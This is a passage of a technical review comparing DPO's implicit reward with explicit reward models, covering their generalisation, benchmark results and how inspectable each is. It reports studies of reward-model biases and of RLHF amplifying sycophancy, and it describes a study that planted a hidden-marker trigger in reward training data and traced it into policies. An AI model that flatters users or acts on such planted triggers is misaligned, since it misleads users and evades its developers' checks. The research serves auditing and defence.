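ρ(a, b) = [a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_v p(v) · q(v)

Here [a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the model's next-token distributions at the positions of a and b, respectively. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ it can be negative, especially if each token is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

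Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.4, "sure" with 0.3, "no" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose the internal state after each answer is a single number for agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.9 for "never". The table shows the effect of one training step, omitting constant factors.

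| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Chosen | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| no | Rejected | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| sure | No | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| never | No | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The explicit model now ranks "sure" above "never", although neither was in the pair. Their implicit rewards are still equal because the step changed only the vectors for "yes" and "no", so "sure" and "never" lost probability in the same proportion.

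### The single-token theorem

This tie lasts for the whole of training, under three main assumptions:

1. The internal states stay frozen.
2. Every training response is one token long.
3. Both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate then brings both to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. But the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training. As in the example, training never moves the vector of a token that is not a training response, so the difference between the implicit rewards of two such tokens stays at zero.

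As the explicit reward model trains, its vector turns towards the max-margin separator, the shortest vector that scores every chosen training response at least 1 above its rejected partner. After enough training, the model is guaranteed to rank correctly every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on whether the model's internal states already reflect the qualities that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

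Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can still generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. In practice, responses have many tokens, most of which occur somewhere in the training data, and training also changes the model's internal states. The theorem describes one mechanism in an extreme case, and experiments are needed to show how much that mechanism matters in a full model.

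### A test with reworded answers

The first such experiment used short answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, this time adjusting all the parameters. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards still had an accuracy of 1, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 0.02.

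An accuracy of 0.02 means that the disagreeing answer almost always gets the higher implicit reward. The single-token theorem predicts a tie, but in longer responses the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text, so their effects on a new response need not cancel, and the ranking can reverse.

The choice of words may have made the result more extreme. Both of the new agreeing answers begin with "My", as did half of the rejected answers in training and none of the chosen ones. DPO would have made "My" a less likely opening, which lowers the score of any answer that starts with it. The scores would still depend more on tokens than on meaning, but other paraphrases might not produce such a complete reversal.

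### Tests on chat and mathematics

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested the models on new UltraFeedback pairs and on versions of the test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. They call these rewordings and translations a token-level shift, because the meaning stays the same while the tokens change. For a domain shift, they used pairs about mathematics and code. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. There, the token-level shift used mathematics pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench, and the domain shift used the chat and code pairs.

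| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs, same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs, same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

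Both kinds of reward fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, so the differences came from how well they generalised. The fifth row gives the clearest support for the token account. After training on one set of mathematics pairs, the implicit rewards did no better than chance on another set, while the explicit rewards were almost always right.

The chat results are more mixed. The implicit rewards were less accurate throughout, but rewording and translation lowered their accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the explicit rewards. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit rewards' low accuracy before these changes to the same cause, since new pairs from the same source also express familiar content in different words.

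The implicit rewards scored lower on the paraphrases (0.579) than on the French versions (0.616), while the explicit rewards scored higher on the paraphrases (0.687) than on the French (0.645). If only the number of shared tokens mattered, the implicit rewards should have done worse on French than on paraphrased English. The formula for ρ may explain why they didn't. An English synonym competes for probability with the word it replaces, so its coefficient can be strongly negative, whereas a French word was never a likely choice in an English sentence, so its coefficient should be close to zero. The gap between the two kinds of reward on French is uncertain, because each test set has only 200 pairs, which implies a sampling error of about three points for a single model.

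The implicit rewards' advantage on mathematics and code came from two of the three test sets. They scored 0.737 on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, compared with 0.513 for the explicit rewards, and 0.830 on code, compared with 0.754. The two were level on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage and leave it for future work. The order on the RewardBench mathematics pairs reversed when the training data changed from chat to mathematics. The explicit rewards rose from chance to 0.988, while the implicit rewards fell from 0.737 to chance.

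The researchers ran further checks to find out why the implicit reward was less accurate on chat. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the reference model from the implicit reward and, separately, gave the explicit model the average of a response's internal states instead of the last one. The accuracy gap remained in both cases. For a third kind of reward, they trained the language model to judge whether a response is correct and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Its accuracy was 0.714 on new UltraFeedback pairs and 0.666 on the reworded and translated ones, much closer to the explicit rewards than to the implicit ones. This reward also uses the model's token probabilities, so the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

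Lin and colleagues found no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but here the gap exceeded ten points for chat. The amount of data is a likely reason. Lin and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs used roughly 100,000 pairs, about fifty times as many as here, and a larger dataset contains more of the phrasings that appear in a test. The same pattern would also follow from Shi and colleagues' argument about data efficiency, so the two explanations are hard to separate in this case.

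### Benchmark scores

Public benchmarks cover many more models, but they usually score finished models, which differ in their training data as well as in the kind of reward. *RewardBench* (2024) evaluates explicit reward models and DPO models side by side on pairs that test chat, reasoning and safety. Lin and colleagues ran their own Gemma-2B rewards on it, keeping the training data the same within each comparison. The explicit reward scored higher after training on UltraFeedback (69.4% against 63.8%) and on the helpful and harmless dialogues (68.5% against 61.6%), but the implicit reward scored higher after training on Chatbot Arena (60.1% against 56.3%).

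*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by requiring the one correct response to be picked from four, so guessing scores 25%. An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters had the top score, 84.1%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 sampled responses.

A reward model's benchmark score was a much weaker guide to its performance in reinforcement learning than in selecting responses. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply if the reward model had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, even when its benchmark score was high. A few points of ranking accuracy therefore matter less for training with PPO than for selecting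 responses.

Zhou and Li (2026) compare finished models directly in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the best fit. For example, a terse, formal response suits a request for a legal definition of armed robbery, and a chatty one suits a request for a talk for teenagers. The table includes two versions of Tulu 3, an open model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter base.

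| Model | Kind of reward | Correct pairs | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |

Zhou and Li conclude from the two Tulu models that an explicit reward model ranks responses more accurately than a DPO policy. The two models share a base model, which makes the comparison closer than most, but it does not control for training data, so some of the seven-point gap could come from differences in the preference pairs.

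The benchmark uses the same four responses for every prompt in a task, and each is the right answer equally often. A reward that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four in the same order would order exactly 50% of the pairs correctly and rank the best response first 25% of the time. The two DPO models did only slightly better than that, so their rankings depended very little on the style the prompt called for.

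## What can be learned by inspecting an explicit reward model

Ranking accuracy does not show what a reward responds to or why it makes errors, even when the accuracy is as low as Zhou and Li found. A developer with an explicit reward model can look for the cause of errors before training any policy on the model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the loss of an "explicit, inspectable" reward model among the disadvantages of DPO. How inspectable such a model is depends on the purpose of the inspection.

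### Five criteria

Inspectability is how well a person can find out what a learned preference signal rewards. It involves five questions, each with a concrete test.

| Criterion | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can a developer score any text at will? | Write an arbitrary prompt and response and obtain a score |
| Attribution | Can a developer trace the score to parts of the text? | Change one part and see whether the score moves as the explanation predicts |
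| Decomposition | Can a developer split the score into named features, such as length or politeness? | Measure how well each feature tracks its name, and look for preferences that no feature names |
| Separability | Can a developer examine and change the signal before it shapes a policy? | Edit the reward, train one policy on each version and compare them |
| Faithfulness | Do the findings predict how the trained policy behaves? | Predict a change in behaviour from the reward, then train a policy and measure it |

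Anyone with access to an explicit reward model can read the score it gives a response. Understanding the reason for that score requires attribution or decomposition, and both can work poorly even when the score is easy to access.

### Scoring every possible answer

Explicit reward models pass the access test because they are built to score any response, whoever wrote it. Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and used each to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma 2 had about 256,000.

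Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one based on Gemma ranked variants of "love" and "wonder" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" at the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, along with the word "homosexuals". An exhaustive search can find results like the low score for "homosexuals" even if nobody thought to test for them. The researchers suspect that identity terms appear disproportionately often in rejected training responses, but this is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

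They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between a model and the volunteers and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a typical model therefore agreed with the volunteers on about 65% of pairs, and with another model on about 78%. Of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words, so some of the disagreement may not come from faults in the reward models.

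Scoring every possible answer is impractical beyond one token, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found high-scoring strings full of emoji and broken grammar, which a policy held close to its reference model would be unlikely to produce.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". Across 54 prompts, they compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The token probabilities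 of the underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing it substantially took around 100,000 pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between a Qwen-based model and either of the others. A high score for "freedom" is therefore weak evidence that the labellers valued freedom, because some of the preference may have been in the network before it was trained on their labels.

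### Tracing a score to parts of the text

An explicit reward model's score is the inner product of a weight vector w and the model's internal state h at the end of the response. Anyone with the model's files can read w, but it does not show how much each word contributed to the score, because h combines information from the whole prompt and response through a network with up to billions of parameters. To look for what caused a score, researchers usually edit the text and score it again.

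In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several formatting features, such as bold text, using 200 pairs of responses for each. The responses in a pair were identical except that only one contained the feature. A model with no bias for or against the feature should score each version higher about half the time. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an explicit reward model, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with emoji higher in only 15%. Because the responses differ in nothing else, the test shows that the feature caused the difference in scores, but a researcher has to know which feature to test.

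Contrastive explanations (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cover more features. The method rewrites responses to vary attributes from a predefined list and records which rewrites change the reward model's preference. It cannot find a cause that is missing from the list, and every new pair of responses needs its own rewrites.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to propose explanations in its own words. Training has four steps:

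1. GPT-4o explains why a target reward model scored one response above another, and the explainer learns to imitate these explanations.
2. The explainer proposes several behaviours that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring response, such as answering the question directly.
3. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.
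4. The explainer trains with DPO on pairs of explanations, with those that passed as chosen and those that failed as rejected.

The researchers evaluated three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. The table gives the results for FsfairX, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the explainer.

| Source of explanations | Adding the behaviour raises the score | Removing it lowers the score | Both |
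|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer, before DPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer, after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The 48.4% was the best result for any of the three reward models tested, so even the best explainer failed at least one of the two edits more than half the time. If the edits moved the score at random, an explanation would pass both about 25% of the time. Contrastive explanations did worse than that, probably because an attribute that both responses share counts as a failure. The table favours the explainer trained with DPO, because the DPO stage trains it on nearly the same test that the table reports. However, the share of pairs in which the explanation correctly predicted the reward model's preference, which is a separate measure, also rose from 73.6% to 91.6%.

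An explanation can pass both edits even if the behaviour accounts for only a small part of the score difference, because the test checks the direction of the change but not its size. The editing model may also alter something else, such as making a sentence sound more confident while tidying it. An earlier method by Reber and colleagues, which He and colleagues mention, corrects for such side effects with a second rewrite. At best, these explanations identify changes that reliably move the score, but they do not describe how the network computes it.

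### Splitting the score into named features

Multi-objective reward models decompose the reward by design, scoring a response on several named qualities and combining the scores. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one such model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored the version with bold text higher in 98% of pairs, but its preferences for lists and emoji were close to neutral, at 50.5% and 55%. Its named qualities mostly concern content, so the preference for bold text must enter through scores named for something else. Each score is named for what the developers trained it to predict, but the network may still use formatting to make that prediction.

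Researchers use sparse autoencoders to re-express a trained model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each nonzero number corresponds to a feature a person can recognise. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained autoencoders on the difference between a reward model's internal states for preferred and rejected responses. They found the number that best tracked each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, but on new data the correlation between the number and its attribute averaged only 0.26.

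They then reserved one number for each attribute and trained it on measured differences between responses and on controlled rewrites, such as a longer version of the same answer. This raised the average correlation to 0.55. Squaring the average correlations gives a rough idea of how much of an attribute's variation the numbers capture, about 7% before this change and 30% after, so even a number trained to represent an attribute misses most of its variation.

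Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a simpler method. They average the internal states for texts with a feature, subtract the average for texts without it, and treat the result as the direction of that feature. To test length, they generated three answers to school mathematics problems: a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, so a padded correct answer could score below a short wrong one. In a separate test, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

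Removing the corresponding directions reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of answer options. It did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences about the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these features are entangled with quality, and with each other, in the preference data. There may be no single direction in the network that corresponds to sycophancy, even though a person can easily recognise it in a response.

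### Changing the reward before it shapes a policy

Removing a direction p of length one from the internal state has the same effect as editing the final weights:

w · ( h − (p · h) p ) = ( w − (w · p) p ) · h

Suppose the internal state has two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for length, and w = (1, 0.5). A short correct answer with state (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a long wrong answer with state (1, 4) scores 3. Removing the length direction (0, 1) changes w to (1, 0), and the scores become 2 and 1. In a real network, length and correctness may overlap, so removing the length direction could also make the model worse at judging correctness. Fein and colleagues checked for this and found no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

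BiasReducer edits the final weights in the same way but adjusts the strength of the edit for each attribute. It chooses the direction by measuring how the internal state varies with the attribute's number in the autoencoder. Liu and colleagues also tried the direction that the autoencoder itself assigns to the attribute. That direction best describes the feature to a person, but it worked poorly for changing the score. Averaged over five reward models, it raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three bias benchmarks, while BiasReducer's usual direction raised it by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

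They then trained two policies with GRPO, one using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and the other using an edited version of that model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses.

| Policy | Training reward | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 | 331 |
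| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 | 291 |

The researchers changed one vector in the reward model, and both policies trained on the edited reward were less verbose than those trained on the original, with no meaningful loss of quality. This is direct evidence that the reward model's preference for verbosity can be separated from its preference for quality. Sycophancy fell too, although Fein and colleagues had found it resistant to this kind of edit. The two results need not conflict, because sycophancy was rare to begin with and the edited reward combined corrections for several attributes.

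Retraining the reward model is another option. He et al. ran their explainer on 50 response pairs scored by a Mistral reward model and identified six suspicious preferences. One was for polished wording, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" in place of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". They added the preferred features to rejected responses and trained the reward model on the edited pairs. Its score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training. Across the three reward models, the targeted data added between 0.4 and 3.1 points over the ordinary data.

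### From the reward to the policy's behaviour

Christian, Thompson and colleagues infer from the highest-scoring words that the differences they found will carry over to language models trained on these rewards. They base this on the scores and not on trained policies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what else such a prediction needs. Let g(x, y) be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so the average of g changes by

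E_π*[g] − E_π_ref[g] = Cov_π_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the reference model's responses. It is positive if responses with the behaviour have a higher average exp(r/β) than the others. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the reference model and β as well as on the reward.

For example, suppose that every agreeing response has reward 1, every correcting response has reward 0, and β is 1. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 73% of the time. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees only 2.7% of the time, even though the bias in the reward is the same.

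Whether sycophancy rises or falls can even depend on β. Suppose that correcting responses have reward 1, while 90% of agreeing responses have reward 0 and the other 10% have reward 5, so that agreeing responses average only 0.5. If the initial policy agrees half the time, the optimal policy agrees 49% of the time at β = 10 but 85% of the time at β = 1, because at the lower β it puts much more weight on the few agreeing responses with reward 5. An inspector who compared only average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

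These calculations assume that training finds the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses predicted which way behaviour drifted. Inspecting a reward model can therefore be informative if the inspector scores responses that the reference model writes.

Zhang and colleagues planted a bias in preference data and traced its effect through to the policy. They first removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. The reward model trained on the remaining data favoured bold text in 57.5% of edited pairs and lists in 51%. They then added pairs in which the response with bold text always won. These pairs amounted to 0.7% of the data and raised the rate for bold text to 88%. The same amount of data favouring lists raised the rate for lists to 77.5%.

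They used the original reward model and three biased ones to label fresh samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained that model with DPO on each set of labels. All four resulting policies used more bold text and more lists than before, including the one trained on labels from the nearly neutral reward model. A possible reason, based on the covariance formula, is that lists in ordinary samples may accompany clearer or more complete answers, whereas the edited pairs hold the content constant. Rewarding those answers would make lists more common even if the reward model gave no reward for the lists themselves. A reward model can therefore pass a controlled test for a bias and still produce a policy with more of the behaviour.

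In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured how much of a reward model's preference transfers to the policy. They planted a preference for responses with a distinctive pattern, such as a short string of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare marker. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data. On two datasets, the marker raised the reward for the pattern by 0.48 and 0.53, but after reinforcement learning it raised the policy's log-probability for the pattern by only about 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers conclude that 17 to 23% of the signal reaches the policy.

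That percentage divides a change in log-probability by a change in reward, and the two have different units. At the exact optimum, ignoring any change in the partition function, a reward difference of 0.48 would change the log-probability by 0.48/β. Full transfer would therefore be a change of 0.48 at β = 1 but 4.8 at β = 0.1, so the percentage cannot be applied to other training runs. The variation between runs is more informative. An audit that wrongly flagged 10% of unaffected policies detected 67% of the affected ones on the first dataset and 60% on the second. Although all the affected policies had trained on the same kind of planted preference, some showed a strong effect and others showed none that the audit could detect.

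A rewarded behaviour can also spread beyond the setting where the reward applies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI does not specify whether this reward came from a model trained on preferences. When its investigators compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward applied only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality, yet during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Inspecting the reward would have revealed the preference but not how far it would spread. OpenAI removed the reward after finding the cause, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and also had the habit.

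## Whether the implicit reward is easier to inspect

DPO leaves no separate reward network to take apart, and its score has a one-line formula. This suggests that the implicit reward might be easier to inspect than an explicit one. The argument has four premises:

1. The score has an exact formula, β log(π/π_ref).
2. Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute it for any text.
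3. It comes with a value for every token.
4. It belongs to the policy that users will meet, so no second model can diverge from it.

All four are true of a model whose training ended with DPO, but some help much more than others with the five criteria (access, attribution, decomposition, separability and faithfulness).

### A formula and two checkpoints

The implicit reward's exact formula gives it little advantage over an explicit reward, which can also be written exactly, as the inner product of a weight vector and the model's final internal state. Both are hard to inspect because neural networks produce the quantities in their formulas, and the implicit reward involves two such networks. The formula might return −3.2 for a response without showing why the response scored badly.

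The second premise concerns access. A developer with both the trained model and the reference model can score any text, as with an explicit reward model, but using the wrong reference model can badly distort the scores. In the example with A, B and C, the optimal probabilities are 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, and the true reward gap between C and A is 1.386. An auditor who lacked the reference model and assumed it gave equal probabilities would compute a gap of only 0.47. One who assumed 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would rank A above C. Not knowing β does less harm, because β only rescales the scores. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) lists the need for both models among the limitations of its method for choosing training data.

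Later training adds another complication. If a developer runs reinforcement learning after DPO, as in the Olmo 3 recipe, the log-ratio between the final model and the SFT model has two parts:

log( π_final / π_SFT ) = log( π_final / π_DPO ) + log( π_DPO / π_SFT )

DPO's implicit reward is only the second part, multiplied by β. To compute it, an auditor needs the checkpoints from just before and just after the DPO stage. Users interact with neither checkpoint, so the fourth premise also fails.

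### Token scores and their causes

For attribution, the best argument for the implicit reward is that it gives each token a score. These scores require no extra work, and in the edited Reddit summaries the low scores fell on the planted errors. A developer can also score unfinished text with an explicit reward model, but that model was trained only on complete responses.

But each score is an advantage, which measures how much a token changed the response's expected reward. A low score on a false salary of $250,000 could mean that the model penalises false statements, large numbers or any detail missing from the post. To find out which, a researcher would have to edit the text and score it again, as researchers already do with explicit reward models. The results may be harder to interpret here, because the implicit reward can change sharply when someone rewords an answer without changing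 its meaning.

Decomposing the implicit reward is harder still. Researchers can reduce an explicit reward's preference for length by editing one vector, but the implicit reward has no such vector. It depends on the internal states at every token, and each state passes through a softmax over the whole vocabulary in both the policy and the reference model. Researchers have therefore looked for DPO's effects inside the trained policy.

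### Inside DPO-trained models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, and an active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the model's internal state. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal state, to recognise toxic text. They selected the 128 neurons whose vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults, and subtracting just one from the internal state made the output less toxic.

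Lee and colleagues then ran DPO with toxic continuations as the rejected responses. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier value, and the toxic vectors were still there. Small changes throughout the network had shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. The researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating those neurons. The published version also studies Llama 2 7B.

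The implicit reward could not have shown whether the network had lost the ability to write toxic text or merely bypassed it. The reward depends only on output probabilities, so it would be the same in both cases if those probabilities were the same.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model. An earlier workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, reported a share of 31.8%, using a different measure based on how far each neuron's output points in the toxic direction.

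Yang and colleagues then sorted neurons by whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. From each of the four groups, they kept the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. The table gives average toxicity scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
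|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The last column is less impressive than it looks, because the four groups include only neurons that moved in the right direction and make up just over half of the total. A better test of the explanation is a method that edits activations according to each neuron's direction, without using values from the DPO model. On Llama, one setting of this method matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241. The effects on text quality were mixed. The edited model predicted Wikipedia text better than the DPO model did, but its continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the originals. Even for a preference as simple as avoiding toxic language, then, DPO works through small changes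 spread across the network. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might spread the preference just as widely, but its developers could edit it without damaging the model that generates text.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, appear to give a more encouraging result. They trained probes on the activations of fine-tuned models to predict whether a text would have received positive or negative feedback. For four small models trained with DPO to be helpful and harmless, the probes were at least 99.9% accurate. Probes on models trained with PPO had the harder task of predicting the reward for individual words. Their predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.02 to 0.09 with the true rewards, which was statistically significant for just one of three models.

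One task had two possible answers and the other a graded scale, so the contrast does not show that DPO makes preferences easier to read. The near-perfect accuracy may not be due to DPO at all. The main results do not include a probe of the same models before DPO, and Lee's and Yang's teams both got accuracies above 90% from toxicity probes trained on models without any preference training. Marks and colleagues also trained models to prefer toxic text, swapped the probe's labels to match, and again got accuracies of at least 99.8%. The labels therefore determine which kind of text is labelled positive, and the probe's accuracy does not show which kind the model learned to prefer.

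In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied the same probes to models trained with DPO, PPO and four other methods. They tested how well a linear probe could distinguish chosen from rejected responses using the model's internal state at the last token of each response. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, DPO made the responses harder to separate than before training, while PPO left separability roughly unchanged.

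DPO trains a model to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, but its loss acts on the probabilities of all the tokens and doesn't require the last internal state to encode how good the response is. An explicit reward model's loss does require this, because the score is computed from the last state. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and scores on a conversation benchmark hardly changed (from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama with DPO, and to 6.23 with PPO). They also didn't alter individual components to test whether these cause the behaviour.

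### Vetting the signal before training

Every implicit reward is zero before DPO starts, so a developer can see an unwanted preference in the scores only after the policy has learned it. With an explicit reward model, by contrast, Liu and colleagues could edit one vector and then train new policies on the corrected reward. A DPO developer can use the first run to find the problem, correct the data and start again from the SFT model, but this requires a second run.

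Developers can also examine the preference data before any run. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, the dataset used for Olmo 3, with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through SFT but not DPO. Their method has three main steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the model's internal states for each response into features, and the program clusters features that tend to occur together.
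2. The program groups preference pairs by the features found in their responses, ignoring which response was chosen.
3. Within each group, it measures how much more often a feature cluster appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and compares the result with the rest of the dataset.

The last comparison removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers then ran DPO and measured how the features of the model's responses changed. Their predictions explained 90% of the variance in these changes. A finer version, which looks for preferences tied to particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. These figures are high, but the researchers used the same features for prediction and measurement, and took the prompts from Dolci itself.

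The audit found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused harmful requests less often. To counteract such a preference, Bhalla and colleagues added a correction to the DPO loss based on how strongly each response expresses the unwanted concept. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. But of four narrower behaviours that the audit had identified, including flattering replies to speculative physics questions, the best intervention reliably reduced only the invention of web links.

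These results weaken the objection that nobody can vet or edit DPO's signal in advance, but they do not make the implicit reward easier to inspect. The audit never computes that reward, and it would work equally well on pairs intended for an explicit reward model.

An audit of the data can also miss changes in behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic examples in Dolci outside the physics questions, and DPO changed their Llama model's general sycophancy only slightly. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it. A developer could detect that shift by using the checkpoints from before and after DPO to score replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user. This is a good use of the implicit reward, but someone must first suspect sycophancy, and the method works only after training.

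### Two senses of faithfulness

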